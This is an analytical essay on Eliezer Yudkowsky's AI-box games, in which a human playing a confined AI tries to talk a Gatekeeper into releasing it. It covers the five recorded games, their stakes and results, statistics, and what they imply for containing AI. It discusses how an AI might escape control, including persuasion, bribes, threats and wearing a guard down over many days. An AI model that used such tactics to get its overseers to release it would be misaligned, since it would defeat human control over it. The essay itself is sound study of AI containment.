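"Unlikely" is a weaker claim than the "no chance" of Person1 in Yudkowsky's dialogue. If Russell had privately given himself a 5 per cent chance of giving in, the result would have surprised him without contradicting his beliefs. His release of the AI is still evidence that a firm resolution isn't enough, provided that his own was firm. Finney's questions about how committed the Gatekeepers had been are therefore especially relevant to this game.

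Little else about Russell is certain. The blog post *AI in a Box Experiment* describes him as a student who had emailed Yudkowsky to say he couldn't see how words from a computer could change a determined person's mind. The post gives no source for this, and it wrongly reports that Gatekeepers kept the box locked in about 60 per cent of the games. Yudkowsky lost two of the five, or 40 per cent.

Members of the SL4 mailing list heard about the game there. In his post of 6 July 2002, Yudkowsky linked to four SL4 messages about it. *AI-Box Experiment*, an online history of the games, cites two messages from March, one from Yudkowsky with the subject "The 'AI Box' experiment" and a reply from Russell. It wrongly labels both "Chatlog", but they are mailing-list messages, and the players kept the chat itself secret.

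The history doesn't quote Russell's reply, and it's unclear from the subject line whether Yudkowsky wrote his message before or after the game. If he wrote it beforehand, Russell played knowing that people on the mailing list were waiting to hear whether he had let the AI out.

### What the Gatekeeper gave up

The handicap, which Yudkowsky would pay the Gatekeeper if the AI stayed in the box, was $10 in Russell's game and $20 in McFadzean's. If the Gatekeeper released the AI, nobody paid anything. Russell and McFadzean both let the AI out and so gave up the money, but neither had risked any of his own. Yudkowsky could have lost $30 over the two games and had no way to make a profit.

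McFadzean did not risk having to pay in the second game, although Yudkowsky's essay calls it a "$20 bet". Yudkowsky's page lists an even bet as a variant for future games, which shows that this game was not one. In an even bet for $10, the Gatekeeper would gain $10 by refusing and lose $10 by releasing the AI, a difference of $20. With a $10 handicap the difference is only $10, so the even bet would give him twice as much reason to refuse. Yudkowsky describes the even bet as a more severe handicap for the AI party, and asks why the AI party would need one.

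The name makes sense because the payment works against the AI party. Yudkowsky had to persuade someone to do something that would cost that person money, and he couldn't offer to reimburse the loss. Still, the payment was only $10 for two hours of typing, and it is hard to believe that anyone played for the money. A Gatekeeper who had said he would hold out probably cared more about having to tell a mailing list that he had failed.

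### David McFadzean, July 2002

McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI. Yudkowsky describes McFadzean as a better-known figure in the community and recalls him saying that the first result "doesn't constitute a proof" and that he was still convinced there was nothing Yudkowsky could say to get out of the box.

He was right that it wasn't a proof. Russell might have been easier to persuade than most people, and people who hear that a stranger gave in learn very little about whether they would too.

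Before accepting the challenge, Yudkowsky asked whether McFadzean believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him either. McFadzean thought about it seriously and answered that he couldn't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to get him to let it out. Yudkowsky then agreed to the bet.

The extra question was important because McFadzean had so far spoken only about Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote his page after this game, and in it he requires future opponents to give the answer McFadzean gave.

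McFadzean seems to have committed himself more firmly than Russell. Arepo also distinguishes them, reporting that the second Gatekeeper said he didn't think it possible that he would let the AI out. This makes the July game the better test of the refusal claim. McFadzean had also known for four months that a Gatekeeper could lose, although the secrecy rule kept him from studying how. Knowing this may have helped him prepare, but it may also have made losing easier, since he wouldn't be the first to admit it.

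The game took place in the first six days of July, since Yudkowsky had linked to three SL4 messages about it by the evening of the 6th. The online history *AI-Box Experiment* gives the subject line of one as "AI-Box Experiment 2: Yudkowsky and McFadzean" and lists a reply from McFadzean.

The advice on Yudkowsky's page contains a few hints of how the first two games went. He tells players to type in their current times before they start, so that they can check the time difference, and adds that he "learned the hard way". Presumably he and one of the Gatekeepers had turned up at different times. He also recommends that the AI party ask for at least two hours, because typing may be slower than the players expect.

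### Two hours was the minimum

The games had a two-hour minimum, but people often say that Yudkowsky talked his way out within two hours. Finney thought so at first, and later retellings repeat it. *AI-Box Experiment* describes a two-hour limit at which the game ends, and *AI in a Box Experiment* says that Yudkowsky had two hours to persuade Russell.

Yudkowsky's figure of four hours for the game with McFadzean is approximate, but he gave it within about a week of playing and had no obvious reason to overstate how long he took to win.

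The mistake makes a rule that protects the AI party seem to favor the Gatekeeper, who would only have to hold out until time ran out. With a two-hour limit, McFadzean would have won his $20, and Yudkowsky would have finished 2002 with one win and one loss.

The length of Russell's game is unknown. When Yudkowsky corrected Finney, he mentioned only McFadzean, so Finney's figure might have been roughly right for Russell. But the minimum time only keeps the AI party from losing early, so Russell could have released the AI before or after it had passed.

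The difference also affects what can be concluded about persuasion from the result. Yudkowsky may have found a better argument in the third hour, or four hours of arguing may have tired McFadzean until he was less able to answer arguments he had already heard. A real AI could also exploit a guard's tiredness, without getting tired itself, so a win of this kind would still be evidence against relying on a lone guard. It would be weaker evidence against a laboratory that changed its guards every hour.

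### Disbelief

People who replied to Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians list mostly argued about what his wins meant. Hales joked that he still had no reason to "take your $20" and went back to criticising the scenario. When Zero Powers asked for the logs, he assumed that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times.

Strangers were more inclined to doubt that it had happened at all. In 2008 Yudkowsky quoted several reactions forwarded to him from the Something Awful forums. One person pointed out that there was no AI at the other end and $10 to be had, and boasted that he could "type 'No' every few minutes" for two hours while reading other web pages.

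He probably could have, much as a Gatekeeper could get by typing "k" after every message. Russell and McFadzean could also have ignored most of what Yudkowsky typed, but they evidently didn't.

Another member of the forums couldn't imagine anyone being that convincing without offering the other person some "tangible incentive". McFadzean had said nearly the same thing before he played. Yudkowsky answers that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brains have searched for one and the search "hasn't yet turned up a path", which doesn't mean no such argument exists. He is right about that, but the failed search doesn't show that one exists either, so readers who can't imagine one need some other reason to believe the reports.

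Yudkowsky writes that such readers are "tempted to deny the data", which is a little unfair. They had only read two people's reports of releasing an AI, and a reader who finds that very surprising may reasonably ask whether the reports are true. *About the AI-Box experiment* goes further, arguing that the games establish only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they decided to let him out. But in a game with no real AI, letting it out consists only of deciding to and saying so, so the objection is strong only if the Gatekeeper sent the message without having made the decision.

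Some readers accepted the wins and tried to explain them. Their guesses included that the AI offered the Gatekeeper a trillion dollars, or that it threatened to destroy the world once it got out unless the Gatekeeper released it immediately. Yudkowsky thought a Gatekeeper would just keep saying no to either. The threat is especially weak because it gives the Gatekeeper a strong reason to keep the AI in the box.

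Doubters and acquaintances of the people involved also disagreed on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game, where Byzantine Laser introduced the first two results in *The AI Box Experiment*. Writing as a scientist, gambler1650 very much doubted that the results were authentic and suggested that the players might even be one person using different accounts. Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of the people involved and that they were very sincere, although they could be wrong or biased. He added that gambler1650 would now have to judge Arenamontanus's own credibility.

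Arenamontanus believed the results but wanted someone to do the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He also passed on a colleague's objection that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few succeed, because prisons check their guards' decisions and punish disloyal guards. A poster called Decivre added that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys. Arenamontanus agreed, but replied that an AI might not need the keys if someone followed its harmless-looking advice or ran a program for it.

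On the same forum, nick012000 proposed a way to get a log. Someone should play as the Gatekeeper, win, admit to having lied about keeping the secret, return the winnings and publish the conversation. He noted that Yudkowsky would never agree to play him now that he had posted the idea. The plan would have cost very little with a handicap of $10 or $20. But the Gatekeeper wins money only if the AI stays in the box, so the log would have shown Yudkowsky failing, and readers still would not have known what he typed to Russell and McFadzean.

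## What happened in the games for thousands of dollars, and why did he stop?

After the two games of 2002, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play against them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. He disclosed this in a short passage near the end of his 2008 essay, which mostly uses the two earlier wins as an example of doing something that looks impossible. He didn't name the Gatekeepers or date the games there, but two of the Gatekeepers added a few details in online comments.

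### What the offers changed

Yudkowsky gives one example of an offer, in which the Gatekeeper would pay him $5,000 if he talked his way out. He says the money tempted him, and that he played only after checking that his opponents could afford to lose it.

The 2002 Gatekeepers were offered $10 or $20 for holding out and risked none of their own money. Under the new offer, a Gatekeeper would owe $5,000 if he released the AI and receive nothing if he held out. The $5,000 is 500 times what Russell gave up by releasing the AI and 250 times what McFadzean gave up.

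Yudkowsky could now make a profit. If he owed nothing when he lost, a one-in-ten chance of winning $5,000 would be worth $500 on average for an evening's work.

The protocol, read literally, forbids such a payment because the handicap is the only material stake it allows. But the Gatekeepers had proposed the payment themselves and had the final say over the rules, so the players could easily have agreed to an exception. The $5,000 offers went much further than the even bet that Yudkowsky's page lists as a variant.

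One reader of the 2008 essay proposed different terms in the comments, offering to put up $2,000 against $100 from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would have broken even by winning one game in 21. The reader had decided on the offer halfway through the essay, knowing only about the wins. After reading about the losses, the reader left the offer open and was more doubtful that Yudkowsky could win.

### Opponents who were curious

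The same reader admitted to not quite qualifying as an opponent under Yudkowsky's usual policy, because they thought a real transhuman AI probably could persuade them. They only doubted that Yudkowsky could do it in a game. Yudkowsky writes that the people offering thousands of dollars did not seem "sincerely convinced" that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, and "were just curious".

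Their offers make sense on that description. Someone who fears a transhuman AI but thinks Yudkowsky has a 1 per cent chance of winning would expect to lose $50 on average by offering him $5,000. In return they would see his arguments, which only players could see while the conversations stayed secret, and they would pay nothing if those arguments failed.

Beating a curious Gatekeeper was less useful to Yudkowsky in his dispute with the AI-boxers, but the Gatekeeper now had a much better reason to refuse. A win would therefore be stronger evidence of Yudkowsky's skill, though weaker evidence about whether a Gatekeeper would refuse.

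### Shulman, Wallace and D. Alex

The Gatekeepers' names come from a later forum discussion of Yudkowsky's achievements, in which a commenter listed all five games in order. According to the list, the third Gatekeeper, Carl Shulman, released the AI, while the fourth and fifth, Russell Wallace and D. Alex, did not. This matches the order of results in the essay, and Shulman and Wallace have each confirmed their own result.

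Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recalled that he played because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. That fits Yudkowsky's description of his opponents well. After losing, Shulman still favoured boxing as one precaution among others.

Some readers gave Shulman's defeat less weight than the two earlier ones. One said it made them "a little suspicious" that Yudkowsky had played Shulman, though they weren't sure why. Another argued that someone with no connection to the Singularity Institute would have been a more convincing loser. This concern is reasonable if Shulman already had a connection when he played, because he would have had more sympathy with Yudkowsky's views than a stranger and perhaps more reason to want Yudkowsky to win. It bears on how strong his defeat is as evidence, and doesn't show that he did anything dishonest.

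Wallace left the fullest account of any of the three games, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He said he was so absorbed that in an earthquake he would probably have "paused to integrate it into the scene" before leaving the keyboard. Another commenter asked whether he had ever seriously considered letting the AI out, and what chance of that a mind-reading observer would have given. Wallace replied that he had considered it seriously throughout but was never on the verge of agreeing. He declined to give a number because he had no statistics to base one on.

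If Wallace's account is accurate, he was attentive and willing to consider the question, and Yudkowsky still didn't come close to winning. Wallace may remember his resolve as firmer than it was, since winners often find it hard to recall how close they came to losing. Only Yudkowsky could compare Wallace's memory with the conversation.

Wallace also fits the description "just curious" less well than Shulman does. He said he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than finding out what would really happen. But he wrote that he believed "no possible entity" could persuade him to do arbitrary things over a chat channel, except an AI that had a complete copy of his mind and enough computing power to run endless experiments on it. That belief is close to what Yudkowsky had required of his opponents in 2002. He wrote this after his win, however, and may have been less certain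 before it. His statement was also about being persuaded to do arbitrary things, which is more than being persuaded to release one AI.

The evidence for D. Alex's game is the commenter's list and Yudkowsky's statement that he lost two games. The list gives no details of the game.

### The five games on record

| Date | Gatekeeper | Money terms | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if the AI stays in the box | Gatekeeper released the AI | Yudkowsky's page; Yudkowsky's July 2002 post |
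| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if the AI stays in the box | Gatekeeper released the AI | Yudkowsky's page; Yudkowsky's July 2002 post |
| Unknown, by 2008 | Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum unknown | Gatekeeper released the AI | Yudkowsky's 2008 essay for terms and result; forum list for the name |
| Unknown, by 2008 | Russell Wallace | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum unknown | Gatekeeper kept the AI in | Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, with Wallace's comments |
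| Unknown, by 2008 | D. Alex | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum unknown | Gatekeeper kept the AI in | Yudkowsky's 2008 essay for terms and result; forum list for the name |

Yudkowsky gives $5,000 only as an example of what people offered, though the figure is often attached to all three later games. Shulman thought the stakes in these games were more than a hundred times larger than before. That would be over $1,000 compared with Russell's $10, or over $2,000 compared with McFadzean's $20. His estimate is consistent with $5,000 but also with many other sums, and the three Gatekeepers may have offered different amounts.

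There is no public record of Shulman's payment, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he owed Wallace and D. Alex anything when he lost. He might have kept the old handicap alongside the new prize, as the reader with $2,000 proposed, or he might have risked only his time. It is unclear who would have kept his winnings. One forum member called the games a clever way of raising funds, which suggests the money was meant for the Singularity Institute, but Yudkowsky says in the essay only that the money tempted him.

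The dates are just as uncertain. *AI-Box Experiment*, the online history, places the offers "sometime during 2004 to 2005" and says Yudkowsky gave up the game in 2005. Its only cited source for the later games is the 2008 essay, which doesn't date them. The history may be right, but the evidence only places the games between McFadzean's defeat in July 2002 and the essay.

According to the same history, Yudkowsky was reluctant at first, and the protocol governed all three later games. Yudkowsky doesn't mention any reluctance. Wallace's statement that he and Yudkowsky followed the protocol supports the second claim for one game. It would be natural for Yudkowsky to use his own published rules in the other two, but neither he nor the other Gatekeepers have confirmed that he did.

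### Why he stopped

In the essay, Yudkowsky explains why he stopped in one sentence: "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He could mean how he behaved during a game once he was losing it, or how he behaved after his run of wins ended. The first reading seems more natural, because he goes on to describe how hard he had tried. He doesn't say what he typed or did that he disliked.

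Yudkowsky had "put forth a desperate effort, and lost anyway". Both the losing and the desperation hurt, and the experience "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He lost two games but describes the aftermath of only one, so either the other loss affected him less or he described both losses as one.

In the essay, a "desperate" effort at a hard problem means going all-out as if one's own life were at stake. Yudkowsky ranks it above trying to improve steadily and below an "extraordinary" effort, which means leaving familiar methods behind. The highest level is setting out to solve the problem while keeping in mind every reason why it can't be done. For someone playing the AI, the main reason is that the Gatekeeper can always say no.

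This attitude makes losing harder to bear. A player who sets out only to do his best can console himself after a loss that he did so. Yudkowsky wanted the player to give up that consolation in advance and aim only to get out of the box. He mentions his losses partly to warn readers about this effect, and advises them to save the approach for "very special occasions".

In the comments, a reader argued that Yudkowsky couldn't have a general method of controlling people, since he would then never have to worry about finding donors for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was "aghast" that readers assumed he had no ethics. He explained that he had wanted to run the original experiment partly because he thought he had an ability that he could never test in real life, and the game let him find out whether he was making a real sacrifice by not using it or just overestimating himself.

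But going all-out against someone meant practising abilities he didn't think he should practise. He had enjoyed thinking in a new way, but that "doesn't make it wise". He also came to suspect that "there wasn't really informed consent", because the Gatekeepers hadn't really understood what they were agreeing to.

The secrecy rule made this last problem hard to avoid. A Gatekeeper agreed to face someone who had set aside the usual ethics of persuasion, but couldn't read an earlier conversation to learn what that was like. Checking that the Gatekeeper could spare the money protected him only from financial harm. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky could surely find people who understood and accepted such treatment. That may be true, but he would have had to tell them more about his methods than he was willing to reveal to anyone.

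Not all of these reasons explain why he stopped when he did. The worries about practising manipulation and about consent applied to Russell and McFadzean as much as to Wallace, yet Yudkowsky was still accepting games after beating both. Then he started to lose. Perhaps losing drove him to use tactics he hadn't needed before, which would have made the ethical worries more pressing. Or, less flatteringly, he may have found the worries persuasive once the games were no longer going well. He leaves room for that reading by calling himself a sore loser in the same essay.

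### Whether he would play again

Yudkowsky didn't rule out another game. In 2013, he described the version in which the Gatekeeper can win at once by typing "AI DESTROYED". He said he would give himself a decent chance of winning it against a Gatekeeper who thought they could keep a superhuman AI in a box, if anyone offered him "sufficiently huge stakes to make me play the game ever again". He had dropped a roughly similar requirement about the Gatekeeper's belief for the money games.

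One forum member replied by mentioning Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, and asking how huge the stakes would have to be. Yudkowsky hadn't given a figure. Another member guessed that a profit of less than $500,000 a year wouldn't justify the likely emotional damage and lost research time.

Members also discussed approaching wealthy people who had not offered to play. Yudkowsky expected such people to be much less willing to lose the money than someone who had proposed the bet. He said the higher-stakes games were "hard enough already" and that he had won one of three. He added that if the plan worked, there would be "certain ethical issues". There is no record of him playing again.

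### The page that still lists two wins

Yudkowsky's page about the experiment omits the later games. A copy stored on 27 July 2026 still says that the test has taken place "on two occasions" and describes only his wins against Russell and McFadzean. His full record is three wins in five games.

The omission has misled people. The reader who offered $2,000 had followed the subject closely enough to want to play but hadn't heard of the losses. A 2011 forum post, written three years after the essay, also described only the first two games. Calling the omission concealment would be unfair, since Yudkowsky reported the losses himself and the missing games include a win.

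## Did the larger stakes cause the losses?

Shulman thinks the larger stakes caused the losses. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote on a web forum that he had won one of his three higher-stakes games, and someone replied, "I was the 1 success out of 3, preceding the two losses." Only Shulman fits that description, because he is the only Gatekeeper on the forum list who released the AI in a game for thousands of dollars.

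Shulman wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the stakes, since he was playing to see Yudkowsky's methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a meaningful incentive from outside the game, whether money or status, to win. In his view, Yudkowsky became overconfident after beating him, accepted the other challenges and lost.

He was more cautious in another discussion, where he suspected that Wallace and D. Alex "may have been less indifferent" to the money than he was, though this was a guess about their motives. Yudkowsky's remark that the higher-stakes games were hard suggests that he also thought the stakes had some effect. Yudkowsky has never said that he was overconfident, and overconfidence would better explain why he accepted the games than why he lost them, given how hard he says he tried.

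Shulman also said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any high-stakes game with a randomly chosen opponent, including one who only wanted to boast online about winning. He made an exception for people who had already put the money in escrow, perhaps because they could more easily think of it as spent. Nobody has tested this prediction, because Yudkowsky has no later games on record.

### A simple model of the Gatekeeper's choice

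A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how the money could matter. Suppose that by the end of the game the Gatekeeper thinks the AI has won the argument within the story. He would like to concede honestly, and that is worth v dollars to him. Releasing the AI costs him a sum S. He gives each dollar of that sum a weight w, which is 1 if he treats it like any other money and 0 if he doesn't care about it at all. He releases the AI only if

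v > w × S

Suppose a Gatekeeper values an honest concession at $200 and gives money its full weight. In a game with the $10 handicap that Yudkowsky offered Russell, he releases the AI after hearing a convincing argument, because he forgoes only $10. If he would have to pay $5,000, he refuses, even though he finds the same argument equally convincing.

If w is 0, the right-hand side is zero whatever the sum, so an indifferent Gatekeeper makes the same choice at $10 and at $5,000. A Gatekeeper who cares slightly about the money can still release the AI. With v at $200 and S at $5,000, he does so as long as w is below 0.04, meaning that he cares about each dollar in the game less than he would normally care about four cents. A person who had written off the money when he agreed to play might care that little.

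Yudkowsky had checked that his opponents could afford to lose, which probably made the sums matter less to them than $5,000 would to most people. But many people mind paying money more than missing a gain of the same size, which would make w higher in the later games and support Shulman's explanation.

In this model, money makes a difference only if the AI party has already persuaded the Gatekeeper. Otherwise, v is zero or less, and he refuses at any stakes. Wallace said he was never on the verge of agreeing. If he was right, he would also have refused with $10 at stake. But the money may have made him less open to the argument from the start, in which case he could honestly report that he had never come close.

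Wallace's remark that the money mattered less to him than finding out what would happen is weak evidence that the stakes didn't affect his decision. By the time he had to decide, he had seen what Yudkowsky could do, and he didn't have to release the AI to satisfy his curiosity. He may have been willing to risk $5,000 to see the attempt and still have preferred to keep the money afterward.

Status is harder to fit into Shulman's account, because McFadzean risked losing status on the mailing list and released the AI anyway. Shulman could answer that McFadzean didn't really care about his status there, but the only evidence for this would be that he released the AI.

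Later players' experience also suggests that Gatekeepers have motives besides money. The AI player who wrote *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* dropped the payment, reasoning that both sides want to play well whether or not there is $10 to win, and the Gatekeeper still won. So the money isn't needed to explain why a Gatekeeper refused to let the AI out in a game for thousands of dollars.

### What the counts show

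Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 or $20 and one of the three played for larger amounts. Shulman's explanation leads to a different grouping, with Shulman himself among the Gatekeepers who had no strong reason to refuse. Yudkowsky won all three games against those Gatekeepers and lost both games against the others.

Five games are very few, so even the second split, which looks much more impressive, could be due to chance. Three wins and two losses can fall in ten different orders. If the stakes made no difference and every order was equally likely, Yudkowsky would have had a 3 in 10 chance of winning both of the small games, as in the first grouping, and a 1 in 10 chance of winning the first three games and losing the last two, as in the second.

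Even the 1/10 figure makes Shulman's explanation look stronger than it is, because he chose his grouping after he knew the results. He can report reliably on his own indifference, and he may well have had good reason to move himself into the other group. But he had no comparable evidence about Wallace and D. Alex. With only five games, anyone who looks for a difference between the winners and losers will probably find one that separates them perfectly.

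The calculation also assumes that Yudkowsky would have played five games whatever the results, but he says he stopped after he started to lose. If he was always going to stop after two losses in a row, a record of three wins and two losses that ended this way must be three wins followed by two losses, so the order is no evidence about the effect of money. If he was instead going to stop at his second loss, whenever it came, the last game must be a loss and the other loss could be any of the first four. In that case the probabilities rise from 3/10 to 1/2 for the first grouping and from 1/10 to 1/4 for the second.

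Another player's results provide a rough comparison. After a win, Tuxedage wanted to find out whether he had been skilful or lucky, so he played the two people who bid the most and lost to both. His game with one of them, Alexei, lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei agreed to pay $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. He owed the $300 whatever he decided, so only the extra cost of losing gave him a financial reason to refuse.

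These losses fit Shulman's prediction. However, Tuxedage writes that he had "once again" selected the highest bidders, so he had apparently chosen at least one earlier opponent the same way, possibly the one he had just beaten. Choosing opponents by their bids also makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the kind of person who offers it.

### Other explanations for the losses

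The same difficulty applies to Yudkowsky's games. One commenter on his 2008 essay thought Yudkowsky had started losing because the people willing to risk thousands of dollars were those who "fetishize their own determination", and admitted to almost being one of them. If so, the larger stakes attracted stubborn Gatekeepers, who would also have held out with only $10 at stake. Yudkowsky's description of his opponents as merely curious is evidence against this explanation, but Wallace's confidence that almost nothing could control him over a chat channel somewhat supports it.

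Yudkowsky may also have been better at persuading people he knew or who thought as he did. Tuxedage advises Gatekeepers never to play against a friend, because a friend will know how to tailor the arguments to them and they will feel more empathy. That might apply to Shulman, but it isn't known how well Yudkowsky knew any of the three at the time. In 2013 Yudkowsky said that some wealthy outsiders would lack the background knowledge needed to role-play the conversation.

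More specifically, one forum member suspected that Shulman and others had given in to an argument about acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the other will do. The Gatekeepers who refused might not have understood the argument or trusted its foundations. This would explain why a better-informed opponent could be easier to beat. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, answering a related suggestion, pointed out that all the games took place before the decision theories behind such reasoning were publicly known in much detail. I doubt the argument would have worked on many people unless Yudkowsky taught them the theory during the game.

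Forewarning is another possible explanation. Shulman, Wallace and D. Alex had good reason to prepare, since they all played after two Gatekeepers had publicly admitted defeat. The last two may also have heard about Shulman's defeat. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that hearing a persuasive argument in advance partly "immunizes" a Gatekeeper against it. But the secrecy rule limited this protection for Yudkowsky's opponents, and McFadzean had lost despite being forewarned.

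The stakes might have affected Yudkowsky more than his opponents. A reader of his essay quoted Benjamin Franklin's warning that when two equally good players compete for a considerable sum, "he that loves money most shall lose", because anxiety confuses him. Yudkowsky admitted that the money tempted him. Franklin's rule would also mean that a Gatekeeper who cared about the money would play worse, contrary to Shulman's explanation. But anxiety probably harms the AI party more, because he has to keep thinking of new arguments, while a nervous Gatekeeper can keep typing "no". Yudkowsky still beat Shulman, so large stakes didn't always stop him from playing well.

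Finally, he may just have been unlucky. If he had a 60 per cent chance of winning each game, whatever the stakes, he would lose both games in any given pair 16 per cent of the time (0.4²).

I think Shulman is probably right that money made some difference, mainly because it would be strange if $5,000 made none. The five results add little evidence. A better test would recruit Gatekeepers first, then toss a coin to decide whether each would owe $10 or $5,000 for releasing the AI. Stubborn, friendly and forewarned Gatekeepers would then be about equally likely to play at either level. The test would need many more than five games, and every Gatekeeper would have to agree in advance to risk owing $5,000.

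### Do outside stakes make the game more realistic?

Shulman's comment also started an argument about which kind of game better resembles guarding a real AI. One forum member thought Shulman was admitting that he hadn't played seriously, and argued that even if little was at stake for him personally, he should have played the part of a guard with a great deal to lose.

Another member replied that this confused the stakes in the story with the stakes outside it. If a Gatekeeper became convinced that releasing the AI would be best for the imaginary world, a bet would give him a reason to refuse anyway. This member concluded that a game without outside stakes is the most realistic, provided that the Gatekeeper can really pretend to be in the scenario.

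That condition is hard to meet. A person in a chat window knows that nobody will die if he is wrong, which may make him more willing to go along with an interesting argument. In the discussion that included the list of games, someone inferred from the results that people become mostly immune to Yudkowsky once they feel "a bit of real fear". On that view, the thousands of dollars at stake gave Wallace and D. Alex a little of the caution a real guard would feel.

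The reply was that a real guard would have much more to gain as well as more to fear, since a Friendly AI might do enormous good. Shulman made the same point in 2013 when someone asked whether his explanation revealed a serious discrepancy between the game and reality. He agreed that it did, but added that a guard's reasons to release the AI would also be real.

Making the danger real would increase both the good and the harm that releasing the AI could do, while a bet adds only to the cost of release. Suppose a Gatekeeper judges that release would do 3 units of good and 2 units of harm, so he favours it. If both are a thousand times larger, he weighs 3,000 units against 2,000 and still favours release. If a bet instead adds 5 units to the cost, he weighs 3 against 7 and refuses. However, a cautious Gatekeeper might demand far better evidence before risking a real disaster than before risking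 an imaginary one, and then a real danger would favour refusal too.

A guard's employer could also give him a one-sided reason to refuse, for example by dismissing anyone who released an AI without permission, even if the release turned out well. The $5,000 bet seems to me a better imitation of that penalty than of the danger from the AI. But it still fits Yudkowsky's protocol poorly, because the Gatekeeper's character has every right to release the AI and so has no employer to fear.

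The protocol also stopped Yudkowsky from promising to return the Gatekeeper's $5,000, whereas a real AI could offer its guard far more than he stood to lose. The guard would still have to believe the offer, and another forum member thought the guard would have no reason to believe any of the AI's promises or threats.

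## How much do five games show about confining an AI?

Yudkowsky sometimes calls the game an "experiment" or a "simulation", but he warns on his page that the outcomes are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He leaves readers to decide whether such evidence is better than none. When he wrote this, he had won twice and never lost.

### What one honest win refutes

An anecdote can show that something is possible, though it is poor evidence of how often it happens. If even one Gatekeeper firmly decided to keep the AI in and then released it, the claim that nobody could be persuaded by text is false. On LessWrong, the forum where several later players reported their games, one defender called this an existence proof. Human social skill has sometimes been enough to get the AI out, so nobody can dismiss the risk from an AI with superhuman social skill. The defender admitted that this argument wouldn't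 interest anyone who expects to measure an AI's social skill or prevent it from acquiring any.

An existence proof needs one genuine case, but not a large sample or a typical Gatekeeper. A critic on the same forum dismissed the games as junk science because nobody recorded or witnessed them. The critic thought people should learn about as much from them as from a television show by Derren Brown, a British magician who specialises in apparent mind control. Viewers of his shows can't easily tell whether the volunteers are in on the trick.

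Another critic pointed out that secrecy can hide flaws in the games even if nobody cheated. A Gatekeeper might have given in because he was tired of being insulted, or because he couldn't check a very long argument without help. Outsiders who can't read the conversation would have to guess each flaw and ask about it. Even then, the players might not consider something a flaw when a reader would.

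A reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* suggested a compromise in which someone both players trust would read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI party offered a bribe. After Tuxedage won as the AI against a Gatekeeper called SoundLogic, a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. No such witness has come forward for Yudkowsky's games, so they are weaker evidence in this respect than some of the games they inspired.

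### Three wins in five

If all the reports are honest and Yudkowsky had the same chance of winning each game, his three wins in five are compatible with any chance from about 15 to 95 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval). He could therefore be a player who usually fails or one who nearly always succeeds. With a chance just under 15 per cent, he would win three or more of the five games only 2.5 per cent of the time. With a chance just under 95 per cent, he would win three or fewer equally rarely.

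It does count heavily against very low values of p. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of three or more wins in five would be

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. At 5 per cent it would still be only about one in 860. Someone who thought a human player had almost no chance should therefore have been very surprised.

These figures assume that Yudkowsky had decided in advance to play five games. If he had instead planned to stop at his second loss, the interval would change little, running from about 19 to 95 per cent.

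The assumption of honesty matters much more. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the players invented the wins. That is about a thousand times the chance that someone with a 1 per cent success rate would honestly win three games out of five. The record should persuade this reader that either Gatekeepers sometimes give in or the players lied, but the reader can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. That judgement depends on how much the reader trusts the players, and on what they make of Yudkowsky also reporting two losses.

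The games weren't independent either. Yudkowsky could learn from each one, later Gatekeepers knew about earlier defeats, and the amount of money at stake changed. At best, p is an average over five rather different contests.

Other people also can't use p to predict how they would do, because the five Gatekeepers were not a representative sample. Even a random sample wouldn't show what a particular person would do. Suppose half of all people would always release the AI and the other half never would. Yudkowsky would win about half his games, but any particular Gatekeeper's chance of giving in would be either 0 or 100 per cent. Three wins in five games are consistent with this, but a determined reader can't tell from them which half he or she belongs to.

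It is also unclear how much better a transhuman AI would do than Yudkowsky. *About the AI-Box experiment* objects that Yudkowsky never defines "transhuman". It argues that if the word only means more intelligent than a human, then humans are "transcats", yet no human can take over a cat's mind by communicating with it. Another forum member compared the Gatekeeper to a two-year-old, who is much less intelligent than a parent but can still refuse to eat vegetables.

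These comparisons are good objections to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take over any mind. They don't show that nobody can be persuaded, because some two-year-olds can be persuaded to eat their vegetables. A Gatekeeper also understands language, so an AI has far more ways to persuade one than to persuade a cat. The member who suggested the two-year-old wondered whether forum members lose because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously".

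### How the game understates the threat

The most obvious difference is that a human plays the AI, thinking and typing at human speed, and has only one evening. Datawitch, the Gatekeeper who wrote about losing, found about four hours of conversation exhausting and imagined having to do it "as an eight-hour shift every day".

An AI that is unlikely to persuade its guard on any given day could still get out if it had enough time. Suppose it had a 1 per cent chance each day, independent of the other days. Over 250 working days it would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of getting out. The real figure could be lower if the guard got better at refusing, or higher if he gradually wore down. But a guard who holds out for two hours has shown little about whether he would hold out for a year.

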